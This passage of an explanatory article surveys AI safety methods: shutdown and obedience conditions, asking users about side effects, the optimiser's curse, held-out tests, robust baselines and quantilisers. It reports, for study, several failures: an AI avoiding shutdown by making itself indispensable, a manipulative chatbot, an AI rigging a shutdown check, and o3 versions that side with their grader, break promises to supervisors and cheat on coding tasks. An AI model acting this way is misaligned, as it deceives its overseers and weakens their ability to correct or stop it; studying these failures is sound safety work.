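So the AI becomes more cautious after a press, but only if it already knows that a press is evidence against u. The press must also provide information that O doesn't already account for.

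Even then, the AI might not shut down. It may have lowered some v while pursuing u, and its best move after people press the button may be to raise that v again. For example, if it had drained a reservoir to make room for a factory, it might stop building and start refilling the reservoir in whatever way it calculates is best. Taylor thought this could be quite dangerous. The bound limits the expected damage only if the AI calculates that damage correctly, and people may have pressed the button because they no longer trusted its calculations.

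### Obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what an AI must do to be non-obstructive when people can ask it to shut down. In their model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then responds. They define three conditions:

- Obedience: the AI is certain to shut down if the person requests it, even in situations where the person would not in fact have done so.
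- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect shutdown to be better than letting the AI continue.
- Caution: people can expect shutdown to leave them at or above a neutral level of utility, which the model sets at 0.

An AI that satisfies all three, ensuring that the person stays vigilant, gives people an expected utility of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person asks the AI to stop and it stops. The result is therefore at least as good as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0.

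Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutdown for every goal in a set, given how people with that goal would behave. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes of goal and behaviour that preserve vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion, in a comment on Turner's proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

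The proof that both conditions are necessary uses a goal that makes any lapse disastrous. If an AI would ignore one request in a million, some goal assigns that failure a loss of a billion, so the expected loss is 1,000. The theorem can require perfect obedience because the set includes goals with arbitrarily large penalties. If every goal's values lay between 0 and 1, the expected loss from cases where the AI should have stopped and didn't could be no greater than their total probability. A small margin would then be enough to allow for rare lapses.

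The model covers only one yes-or-no request, and the theorem leaves out changes of goal that make people less attentive. Turner's baseline is never having switched the AI on, while Carey and Everitt's is shutting it down after it has begun to act.

The difference matters for the AI that replaces a city's water software. Once it has removed the old software, shutdown is worth −10 and finishing the job is worth −2. A vigilant person would let it finish, so the AI can be obedient and still leave the city worse off than if it had never started. Caution prevents this by requiring shutdown to be worth at least 0. But an AI can be non-obstructive in their sense without being cautious, so a non-obstructive AI can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

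They also show that an AI can serve people's present goal well and still be obstructive. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, yet shuts down exactly when that is best for the user. If the user later cares only about obedience, the chatbot scores −1, while shutdown scores 0. So correctly guessing what people want can't replace obedience if their goals may change.

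Vigilance and caution are defined by people's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to keep people vigilant, and using impact penalties to make the AI cautious. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) objects that the approach is limited in practice because it needs an explicit utility function. It proposes a small set of separate objectives, with deference to people ranked above performance on the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to make an AI with any goal accept shutdown, but relies on the original goal to keep people vigilant and the AI cautious. Designers therefore still have to solve part of the problem, and they may have written that goal badly.

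### Asking people which changes matter

Designers can start with a wide set of goals and let people narrow it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The robot sorts the building's features into those it knows it can change (free), those it knows it must not change (locked), and the rest (unknown). It treats unknown features as locked until the user tells it otherwise. In Taylor's terms, V contains a function for each unknown feature that rules out any plan that changes that feature, and the user's permission removes the function.

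The robot only needs to ask about features that could change its best route, and Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds all of them. In their example, the quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes go through a door, and some also require moving a box. The robot doesn't ask about a second door and another box, because no answer about them would change its best route.

Suppose the robot can ask only once, about at most k features. They choose the question that minimises the maximum regret:

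regret(q) = max over q′ and c of [ value(q′, c) − value(q, c) ]

Here q′ is another question the robot could have asked, c is the set of unknown features it is actually allowed to change, and the value is that of the best route it can safely take after hearing the answer. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps, the carpet route takes 8 and the door route takes 12. The robot can ask about the carpet or the door, but not both.

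| Question | Only the carpet is free | Only the door is free | Both are free | Neither is free | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 8 steps | 20 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Door | 20 steps | 12 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. Comparing only the worst outcomes wouldn't settle which question to ask, because either one can leave the robot with the 20-step route. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found a similar advantage when a system was unsure of the reward and could ask about it. Policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than those chosen for their worst-case value.

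Choosing the plan itself by regret is risky, though. Suppose a plan does 1 point worse than inaction under one possible goal and 10 points better under another. Its maximum regret is 1, while that of doing nothing is 10, so an AI that minimizes maximum regret would carry out the plan and give up the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using regret only to choose the question. The robot's final route still changes only features it knows are free, so a poorly chosen question makes the robot less useful without reducing its safety.

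They tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It matched an exhaustive search for the best question and needed less computation. A greedy method that builds a question piece by piece did nearly as well when the question could cover only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The simulations assume that the user always answers correctly, and that the robot can't infer anything about the other carpets from permission to dirty one.

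The 2018 method starts with a safe route to the switch and looks for a better one. Paralysis is more serious when every route changes something the robot has no permission to change. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) point out that staying put would be "trivially safe" but useless. Their robot therefore asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for a complete route or knows that no safe route exists.

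The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. In one example, the first of two routes changes features 1 and 2, and the second changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the others have a 60% chance each. If the robot starts with features 2 and 3 because they are more likely to be free, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

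Finding the best order of questions takes too long when there are many features, so the paper proposes two shortcuts. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order. Unlike Taylor's rule, the shortcuts require an estimate of how likely people are to permit each change.

Asking works well here because the robot has a complete model of the building, and people understand every feature it asks about. Someone who knows what is in a box can say whether the robot may move it. A superhuman optimiser's plan might alter things people have no words for, and people might give permission without understanding the consequences. The robot also protects only the features in its model. If nobody has added the cat to the model, the robot won't ask whether the cat may get out.

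## What happens when the best-looking of many plans is tested?

Most of the examples so far assumed that the judge scores plans correctly, but real judges make mistakes. Even random mistakes can let a plan that is worse than doing nothing pass the test when an optimiser searches many plans for the one the judge will score highest. The more plans the optimiser tries, the larger the judge's biggest overestimate tends to be.

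### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect for people who choose between options by estimating what each is worth. Every estimate may be right on average, yet the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

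V_a − v_a ≥ V_a − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right one holds because a has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero, since b's estimate is right on average. The disappointment V_a − v_a therefore averages zero or more.

Suppose every plan is worth exactly as much as inaction, and the judge's estimate of each plan's gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 (the standard error). The last column gives the margin over inaction that the test would have to require for the best-looking plan to pass only 5% of the time.

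| Plans searched | Average highest estimate | Chance that it is above 0 | Margin for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 99.9% | 2.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | practically 100% | 3.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | practically 100% | 5.32 |

With even ten plans to choose from, a test that only asks whether the estimate is above zero rejects almost nothing.

Disappointment is greatest when all the plans are equally good, because only luck determines which one looks best. When the plans really differ, the best one is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans truly worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally gave the average disappointment as 0.22 standard errors, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007.

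It also shrinks if the errors on different plans rise and fall together. Overrating every plan equally doesn't change which one looks best, but it can make all of them look better than inaction. A judge who underrates inaction by 1 adds 1 to every plan's apparent gain, however few plans the optimiser tries.

In the table, the winning plan is disappointing but does no harm, because it is exactly as good as doing nothing. If all 1,000 plans were instead truly worth −1, the highest estimate would average 3.2 − 1 = 2.2, so a harmful plan would pass easily. Random errors are therefore dangerous when the typical plan is worse than doing nothing.

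### A margin that grows with the search

The most direct remedy is to require a plan to beat doing nothing by the margin in the table's last column. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that N worthless plans all stay below a margin m is Φ(m)ᴺ, where Φ(m) is the chance that a single standard normal error stays below m. For this chance to be 95%, m must be 1.64 for one plan, about 5.3 for a million, and about 7.4 for a trillion, so the margin grows slowly with the number of plans.

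Still, the higher margin makes good plans much less likely to pass. A plan truly worth 3 standard errors more than inaction has a 91% chance of passing if it is the only plan, but only about a 1% chance of clearing the higher margin if it is one of a million.

Setting the margin also requires knowing how large the judge's errors are and how they are distributed. If the true standard error is 2 but the designers think it is 1, a margin of 5.3 is only 2.66 standard errors, and about 3,900 of a million worthless plans will exceed it. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more large errors than the normal distribution, a single plan needs almost the same margin as it would under the normal, 1.63 standard deviations, but a million plans need 11.4. A designer who checked the judge on one plan at a time might never notice that the errors weren't normal.

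Designers could average many judges' scores to reduce the errors, but Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that this can't remove errors the judges share. A hundred independent judges would cut the standard error to a tenth of a single judge's. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging still reduces their random noise, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

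### Subtracting several standard deviations

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks statisticians solved this form of Goodhart's law decades ago. Dearnaley suggests that the AI estimate how uncertain it is about each plan's value, then subtract several standard deviations from its estimate before comparing plans, with five as a rule of thumb. Five is close to what the calculation above gives for 200,000 plans at a 5% error rate.

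If all plans are equally uncertain, this is just a margin. If they aren't, it also changes which plan wins. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a drastic plan has an estimated gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. After the subtraction they score

familiar: 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1
drastic: 10 − 5 × 3 = −5

The drastic plan now scores lower than doing nothing. The AI also has a reason to learn more about the plan, for instance by running a small, safe experiment. If the experiment lowers the estimate to 8 and the standard deviation to 1, the plan scores 3 and passes. Dearnaley sees this as an advantage over a fixed penalty on unfamiliar plans, which would block good new ideas permanently.

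How many plans the AI should count is unclear, because a search may try thousands of slight variations on one idea. Dearnaley suggests counting only the plans that could plausibly be the best given their error bars, then narrowing the bars to suit that smaller number and counting again until the number stops changing. Dearnaley accepts that real errors may be correlated and may have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and offers heuristics rather than an exact rule.

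The method works if the AI knows how uncertain it is. If it wrongly believes that the standard deviation for the drastic plan is 1, that plan scores 10 − 5 = 5 and beats the familiar one. The AI has the least evidence about the size of its errors when a plan is unlike anything it has seen, so calling the problem solved seems too strong.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The judge starts with a prior, a belief about how good plans of this kind usually are, and combines it with the estimate for the plan in question. If true gains are normally distributed with average μ and standard deviation s, and the estimate has a standard error of σ, then

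expected gain = μ + [ s² / (s² + σ²) ] · (estimate − μ)

A noisy estimate moves the judge only a little way from the prior. Suppose plans average −1 with s = 0.5, and σ = 1. The fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so an estimate of 3 gives an expected gain of −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, and the plan fails. Setting the expected gain to zero gives the general threshold, which Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use for deciding whether an AI system should accept a change to itself:

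accept if estimate > −μσ²/s²

Here the threshold is 1 × 1/0.25 = 4. If the prior is correct, the judge doesn't need to know how many plans the optimiser tried, because the shrunken estimate is right on average even for the best-looking plan.

The rule is strict. Among a million such plans, about 23,000 are truly better than inaction, but only about four have estimates above 4. The highest estimate averages 4.4, which corresponds to an expected gain of only 0.09.

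If every plan has the same prior and the same standard error, shrinking the estimates affects whether the best-looking plan beats inaction, but not which plan looks best. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related distinction for experiments, and shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the best option or to know what the chosen one is worth. The second goal applies here, because comparing a plan with inaction requires an estimate of what the plan is worth.

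The test becomes stricter only if μ is below zero. If the designers believe that plans are on average as good as inaction, the threshold is 0, and a plan whose estimate shrinks from 3 to 0.6 still passes. Designers therefore need grounds for believing that plans are worse than inaction on average. Ben-Haim raises the same problem for the Bayesian remedy as a whole, asking where the probabilities are supposed to come from.

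### If drastic plans usually do harm

Dearnaley argues for a pessimistic prior in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, because acting on mistaken beliefs is a bit like acting at random, and random actions push the world towards what it would be if nobody had arranged it. Guessing every answer on a test with five choices per question scores about 20%, so a student who already has most answers right would lower their score by replacing them with guesses. Similarly, throwing grenades around a city will almost certainly make it worse. The exception is a place that is already worse than random, such as a minefield, where grenades might help by setting off the mines. Dearnaley concludes that a careful AI has to limit its impact to stay where its models of the world and of human preferences are reliable.

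A prior of this kind can produce an impact limit without a separate penalty, as a short derivation, offered here as an illustration, shows. Let d measure how drastic a plan is, and suppose the average gain of plans at that level is μ = −κd, where κ is a positive number. Putting this into the threshold gives

accept if estimate − (κσ²/s²) · d > 0

This has the form of an impact penalty with λ = κσ²/s². Instead of picking λ directly, the designer must estimate how much harm drastic plans usually do, how much they vary and how noisy the judge is. The table shows the effect of each.

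| Kind of plan | Average gain μ | Spread s | Standard error σ | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Drastic, reliably harmful | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Drastic, sometimes very good | −5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The same, with poorer evidence | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A prior belief that drastic plans are bad on average limits impact when those plans are reliably harmful or when the judge can't estimate their value well. The low average isn't enough by itself. If some drastic plans are very good and the judge can tell which, the threshold for a drastic plan is lower than for a small change.

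Hu and Tang's experiments give some evidence about when a pessimistic prior is justified. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and measured each rewrite on 600 questions not used to choose it. On a task of sorting questions by type, 75 to 100% of first rewrites improved on a crude one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was negative in every setting. This fits Dearnaley's argument, since changes did most harm once the instruction was already good. It also suggests that one prior won't suit every part of the world, since the belief that large changes do harm is more plausible for a working power grid than for malaria.

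### Testing on fresh evidence

Designers can avoid estimating a prior if they have evidence that was not used in the search. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) build a test on such evidence into learning algorithms they call Seldonian. Each algorithm works in three steps.

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a single candidate that scores well and seems likely to pass the test.
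3. It tests that candidate on the other part, and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

Let g be how much more undesirable behaviour the new policy produces than the existing one. The candidate passes if

mean(g) + t · sd(g)/√m ≤ 0

Here m is the number of test cases, sd(g) is the standard deviation of g across them, and t is about 1.65 for a 5% error rate when m is large. With 400 cases and a standard deviation of 1, the last term is 1.65/20 ≈ 0.083. A policy that reduces the undesirable behaviour by 0.1 on average therefore passes, while a reduction of 0.08 is too small.

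The margin stays the same whether the search considered ten candidates or a million, because only one is tested. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the guarantee holds however the algorithm found its candidate, provided that the search never used the test data. Candidates tend to look likelier to pass during the search than they are, so the tutorial doubles the margin at that stage. This reduces wasted tests but isn't needed for safety.

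Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. If no new policy passed its test, the patient stayed on the existing one. This is like requiring a plan to beat doing nothing, except that the baseline is the existing policy instead of inaction. They point out that the framework can't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

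Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the test to language models. They trained a model to be helpful while limiting its harmfulness, then checked its harmfulness on prompts they had held back. They allowed a failure rate of 10% and saw no failures in 30 trials. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show the test stopping a bad one. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-back ones. Finally, a second model scored the responses, and testing on new prompts can't reveal its scoring mistakes.

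### Using the evidence more than once

Testing a plan on fresh evidence gives less protection if the optimiser can try again after a failure. If each harmful plan has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 14 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports this problem in language-model agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions and keep any edit that raises their score on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 spurious edits per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

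Shawn's remedy tests each edit with a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and counts only problems that one version solves and the other doesn't. On each of these, it bets half its current wealth on the edited version, and it accepts the edit once its wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If an edit doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. But the limit applies to each edit separately, so a thousand useless edits could still produce up to 50 false acceptances on average.

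Stricter rules for accepting an edit don't always improve the final result. Hu and Tang compared several of them with keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 test items, choosing an edit on half the items and confirming it on the other half lowered the models' final scores by 1.6 points, and a threshold based on a prior lowered them by 2.1 points, though neither difference was statistically significant. The rules rejected some useful edits along with the bad ones, which matters less if a bad change could be disastrous. Hu and Tang still recommend holding back some items for a final audit. In their runs, using 64 unused items removed the average exaggeration in the reported gains, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

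### Fresh outcomes or another model

A second set of data helps less if the judge uses it to fit another model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a system for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods, which use a fitted model to predict how people would have done elsewhere, still reported gains in employment of about 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that large false gains can remain even if one model chooses the policy and another, fitted to separate data, evaluates it. The two models can share a bias because the same fitting method produced both.

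The safer approach uses only recorded outcomes from cases where the past decision matches what the new policy would have done. It gives more weight to rarer decisions, so if the old policy chose at random and took some action 1% of the time, each of those cases counts 100 times. A few cases can then largely determine the estimate, and if the old policy never took the action, there are no cases to use. The approach therefore favours plans close to what people have already tried. For a superhuman optimiser's most original plans, the judge would have only a model's predictions unless somebody could first try them on a small scale.

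### Holding back part of the goal

*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on an AI alignment forum, applies the idea of fresh evidence to the goal itself. It compares extreme plans to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Programmers detect overfitting by testing the model on data they held back. The post suggests that designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give some of the descriptions to the optimiser and hold back the rest as a "validation goal".

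If the goal is to have hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes, the held-back conditions might be that nobody hears a loud noise, the number of people in the house stays the same and the plan uses the kettle in the kitchen. A sensible plan should meet them without being designed to. If the plan fails one, the AI shuts down, and the designers take this as a sign that something is wrong with the goal.

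Unlike more data of the same kind, these conditions can reveal something the original goal left out. Suppose a harmful plan has a 30% chance of breaking each of ten conditions. If those chances are independent, the probability that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But they may be far from independent. If every condition concerns the house, a plan that poisons a distant river could satisfy them all.

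One commenter objected that the check would also reject clever, unexpected solutions, such as making coffee without the kettle. The post's author replied that it won't if the conditions include only things people really want. On that view, the kettle shouldn't be on the list unless the user cares about it. The author also warned that designers who keep rewriting the goal until a plan passes are in effect training on the validation set.

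The main weakness is that a planner with information about the check will look for ways to get past it. The author therefore proposes giving the AI a conditional goal: pursue the task if its description is correct, and otherwise shut down. To find out which applies, the AI simulates a planner with the same task but no information about the check, and tests whether the simulated planner's plan passes. The author compares this to a medical test, which patients don't tamper with because they need the true result to choose a treatment.

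A commenter doubted the comparison because patients want the truth in order to be healthy, while an AI that prefers doing the task to shutting down might want the plan to pass regardless of the truth. The author replies that the AI's goal depends on whether the description is correct, so the AI gains nothing by rigging the result. That works only if the designers can define "correct" as a fact the AI can't change, which the author admits could be very difficult. As a precaution, the author would make the AI value shutdown more highly than the task, so that if it could rig the check, it would rig it to fail. The simulated planner must also remain unaware of the check, because otherwise it could design its plan to meet the held-back conditions, and passing them would no longer show that the goal is sound.

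## Can the test hold against plans that exploit the judge's mistakes?

Fresh evidence protects against a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If a judge always overrates a certain kind of plan by 10 points, it will do so again in a second test. An optimiser that searches for high scores will tend to find such plans, even if it has no information about the judge's mistake.

### What a guarantee requires

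Let J(π) be how much better than inaction the judge thinks a plan is, and V(π) how much better it really is. Suppose the designers know that the judge overrates no plan within the optimiser's reach by more than B. Then

V(π) ≥ J(π) − B

If the test requires J(π) to be greater than B, any plan that passes really does beat doing nothing, however the optimiser found it.

An optimiser can exploit a judge that is accurate on average. Suppose the judge is exactly right about 999,999 plans out of a million and overrates the last one by 1,000. The average error is 0.001, and somebody who checked 1,000 plans at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the overrated one. But if that plan's inflated score is the highest, the optimiser will choose it every time. This is worse than the optimiser's curse, where the largest error grows only slowly with the number of plans.

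Designers who can't bound the judge's error for every plan can instead limit which plans the optimiser can reach, or how strongly it can favour any one of them.

### Models that side with their grader

An optimiser can find a judge's mistakes by chance, but it is more likely to find them if it has learned to predict what the judge will approve and to aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this tendency in language models trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a grader scores the model's outputs, much as a judge scores plans.

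The tendency is hard to see because a model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave alike when the developers and the grader prefer the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models the false belief that these preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and company leaders who want another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preferences over the company leaders'.

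They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions tended more strongly to side with the grader. The models' preferences between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, also describes an honesty test. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

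| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards its grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that learned to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average shift was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the version that cheated.

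The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one older model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. It is still a reason for designers not to rely on luck. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a model like it might propose good plans where the judge's standards were right, but it would be least trustworthy where they were wrong.

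### Scoring the plan and the baseline in the same model

One way to bound the judge's error is to have the judge consider every model of the world that fits the evidence. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, do this for an organisation, such as a hospital, that wants to improve on its current policy using limited data. They estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result and bound how far each estimate could be from the truth. The models within those bounds form an uncertainty set. Their baseline is the current policy, but it could be inaction instead.

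The usual test compares the plan's worst result in the set with the baseline's best result. That can be far too strict, as an example with two models shows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 5 | 1 |
| Inaction | 4 | 0 |
| Plan's gain | 1 | 1 |

The plan fails the usual test because its worst result is 1 and the best result of inaction is 4. But the 1 and the 4 come from different models, and at most one of those models can be right. Whichever it is, the plan beats inaction by 1. The usual test is so strict that inaction fails it when compared with itself, because inaction's worst result is 0 and its best is 4.

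Petrik and colleagues instead compare the plan and the baseline within each model and choose

π* = the policy π that maximises [ min over ξ in Ξ of ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ) ]

Here Ξ is the uncertainty set, ξ is one model in it, π_B is the baseline, and ρ is the return a policy would earn in that model. This approach, called robust baseline regret, guarantees that the policy can't do worse than the baseline if the true model is in the set. Taylor's minimax rule has the same form, with utility functions in place of models, and gives the same kind of guarantee.

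A policy may also have to choose between actions at random to guarantee a gain on average. Suppose one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and matches it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action is certain to beat the baseline, but tossing a fair coin between them gains ½ on average in both models.

This approach lets an AI keep the baseline where its model is poor and depart from it where the model is good. Petrik and colleagues ran two simulations, one of a website's dealings with its customers and one of a battery used to buy and sell electricity. An approximate version of their method gave the best results in most cases. In the website simulation, a policy that treated the estimated model as exact could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

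They had to use an approximation because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for a single policy is NP-hard. If a judge evaluating a superhuman optimiser's plan fails to find the worst model, it will overrate the plan, and the plans with the highest scores may be the ones whose worst models are hardest to find.

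The error bounds also become very loose for actions that people have seldom tried. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for them:

e = √( (2/N) · log( S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

N is the number of observations of the action in that situation, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and δ is the allowed chance that any of the bounds is wrong. Suppose there are ten situations and two actions, and δ is 5%. After 100 observations, e is about 0.51, on a scale where 2 means the estimate could be completely wrong. With six observations or fewer, the formula gives more than 2, so it rules nothing out. A plan built on untried actions will therefore usually fail the test, whether it is good or bad.

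Finally, Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known. If a judge's reward leaves out the vase, every model in the set uses that same reward, so comparing the options within each model won't reveal the mistake. They say their method extends easily to uncertain rewards, but the set would then have to include a reward that counts the vase. Even a judge that estimates expected value accurately can still approve gambles such as the lottery between the best and worst futures.

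### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids causing new kinds of disaster without being told what they might be. It starts with a large set of world models and a degree of belief in each, and updates those beliefs as it learns. At every step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
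2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.
3. It either follows that policy or asks a mentor, such as a person, to choose the action. It always asks if the worst-case reward is 0 whatever it does, and it is likelier to ask if the mentor might do much better.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. For each model of the world, one can imagine a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever, so nothing the agent observes before E can count against the twin. If β is high enough, the twin of the true model stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

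The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / ( c · w )

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is its initial belief in the twin, divided by w. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, then c · w = 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995. With β = 0.95, the formula gives 1 − 50 = −49, which is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so the agent begins with a much stronger belief in the true model.

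The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true model of the world is in the agent's set.
- The set contains every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, and checking whether E has happened fits comfortably within those limits.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, although the agent considers 0 possible.
- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks. To rule out E altogether, people must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

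The first assumption is easier to accept here than in most such results because the set of models can be enormous. But a larger set makes the agent harder to run, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version. They present the agent as an ideal for others to approximate.

The designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. This is an advantage over relying on a judge who must understand what is wrong with each plan. However, the agent can't tell good new events from bad ones, so it may well leave the first use of a new cure to its mentor. The theorem also doesn't protect against harms that have already happened once.

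Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter don't show how long any of this takes.

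### Choosing at random from the good plans

The alternative is to accept that the judge will make large mistakes and to stop the optimiser from singling them out, as Jessica Taylor's quantiliser does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a base distribution γ over plans, which might describe how often a person would come up with each one. It ranks the plans by u, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of plans.

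As with the fraction φ in Kosoy's scheme, no plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

P(π) ≤ γ(π) / q

Since this holds for every plan, it also limits expected harm, whatever the harm is:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base

If plans drawn from the base do 0.001 units of harm on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 units on average. This limit holds without anyone having to say which plans are harmful. Taylor proved that, of all the ways to choose a plan that keep to this limit for every possible kind of harm, the quantiliser achieves the highest expected u.

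She also connected the design to a choice between acting and doing nothing. Suppose the judge's errors, averaged over the base distribution, come to no more than k. Then the quantiliser's true expected gain is at least

(gain according to the judge) − k/q

The AI acts only if this is above zero. The designers need to bound the judge's average error over ordinary plans, whereas with a maximiser they would need to bound the error on every plan. Taylor showed that if they know only the average bound, either a quantiliser or doing nothing gives the best worst-case result.

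Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. The judge scores 999 of them correctly, and their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan would do 100 points of damage, but the judge scores it just above 10, so it ranks first.

| Fraction q | Chance of the bad plan | Gain according to the judge | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any plan) | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.5 | 8.4 |
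| 0.01 | 10% | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.001 (the top plan) | 100% | 10.0 | −100 |

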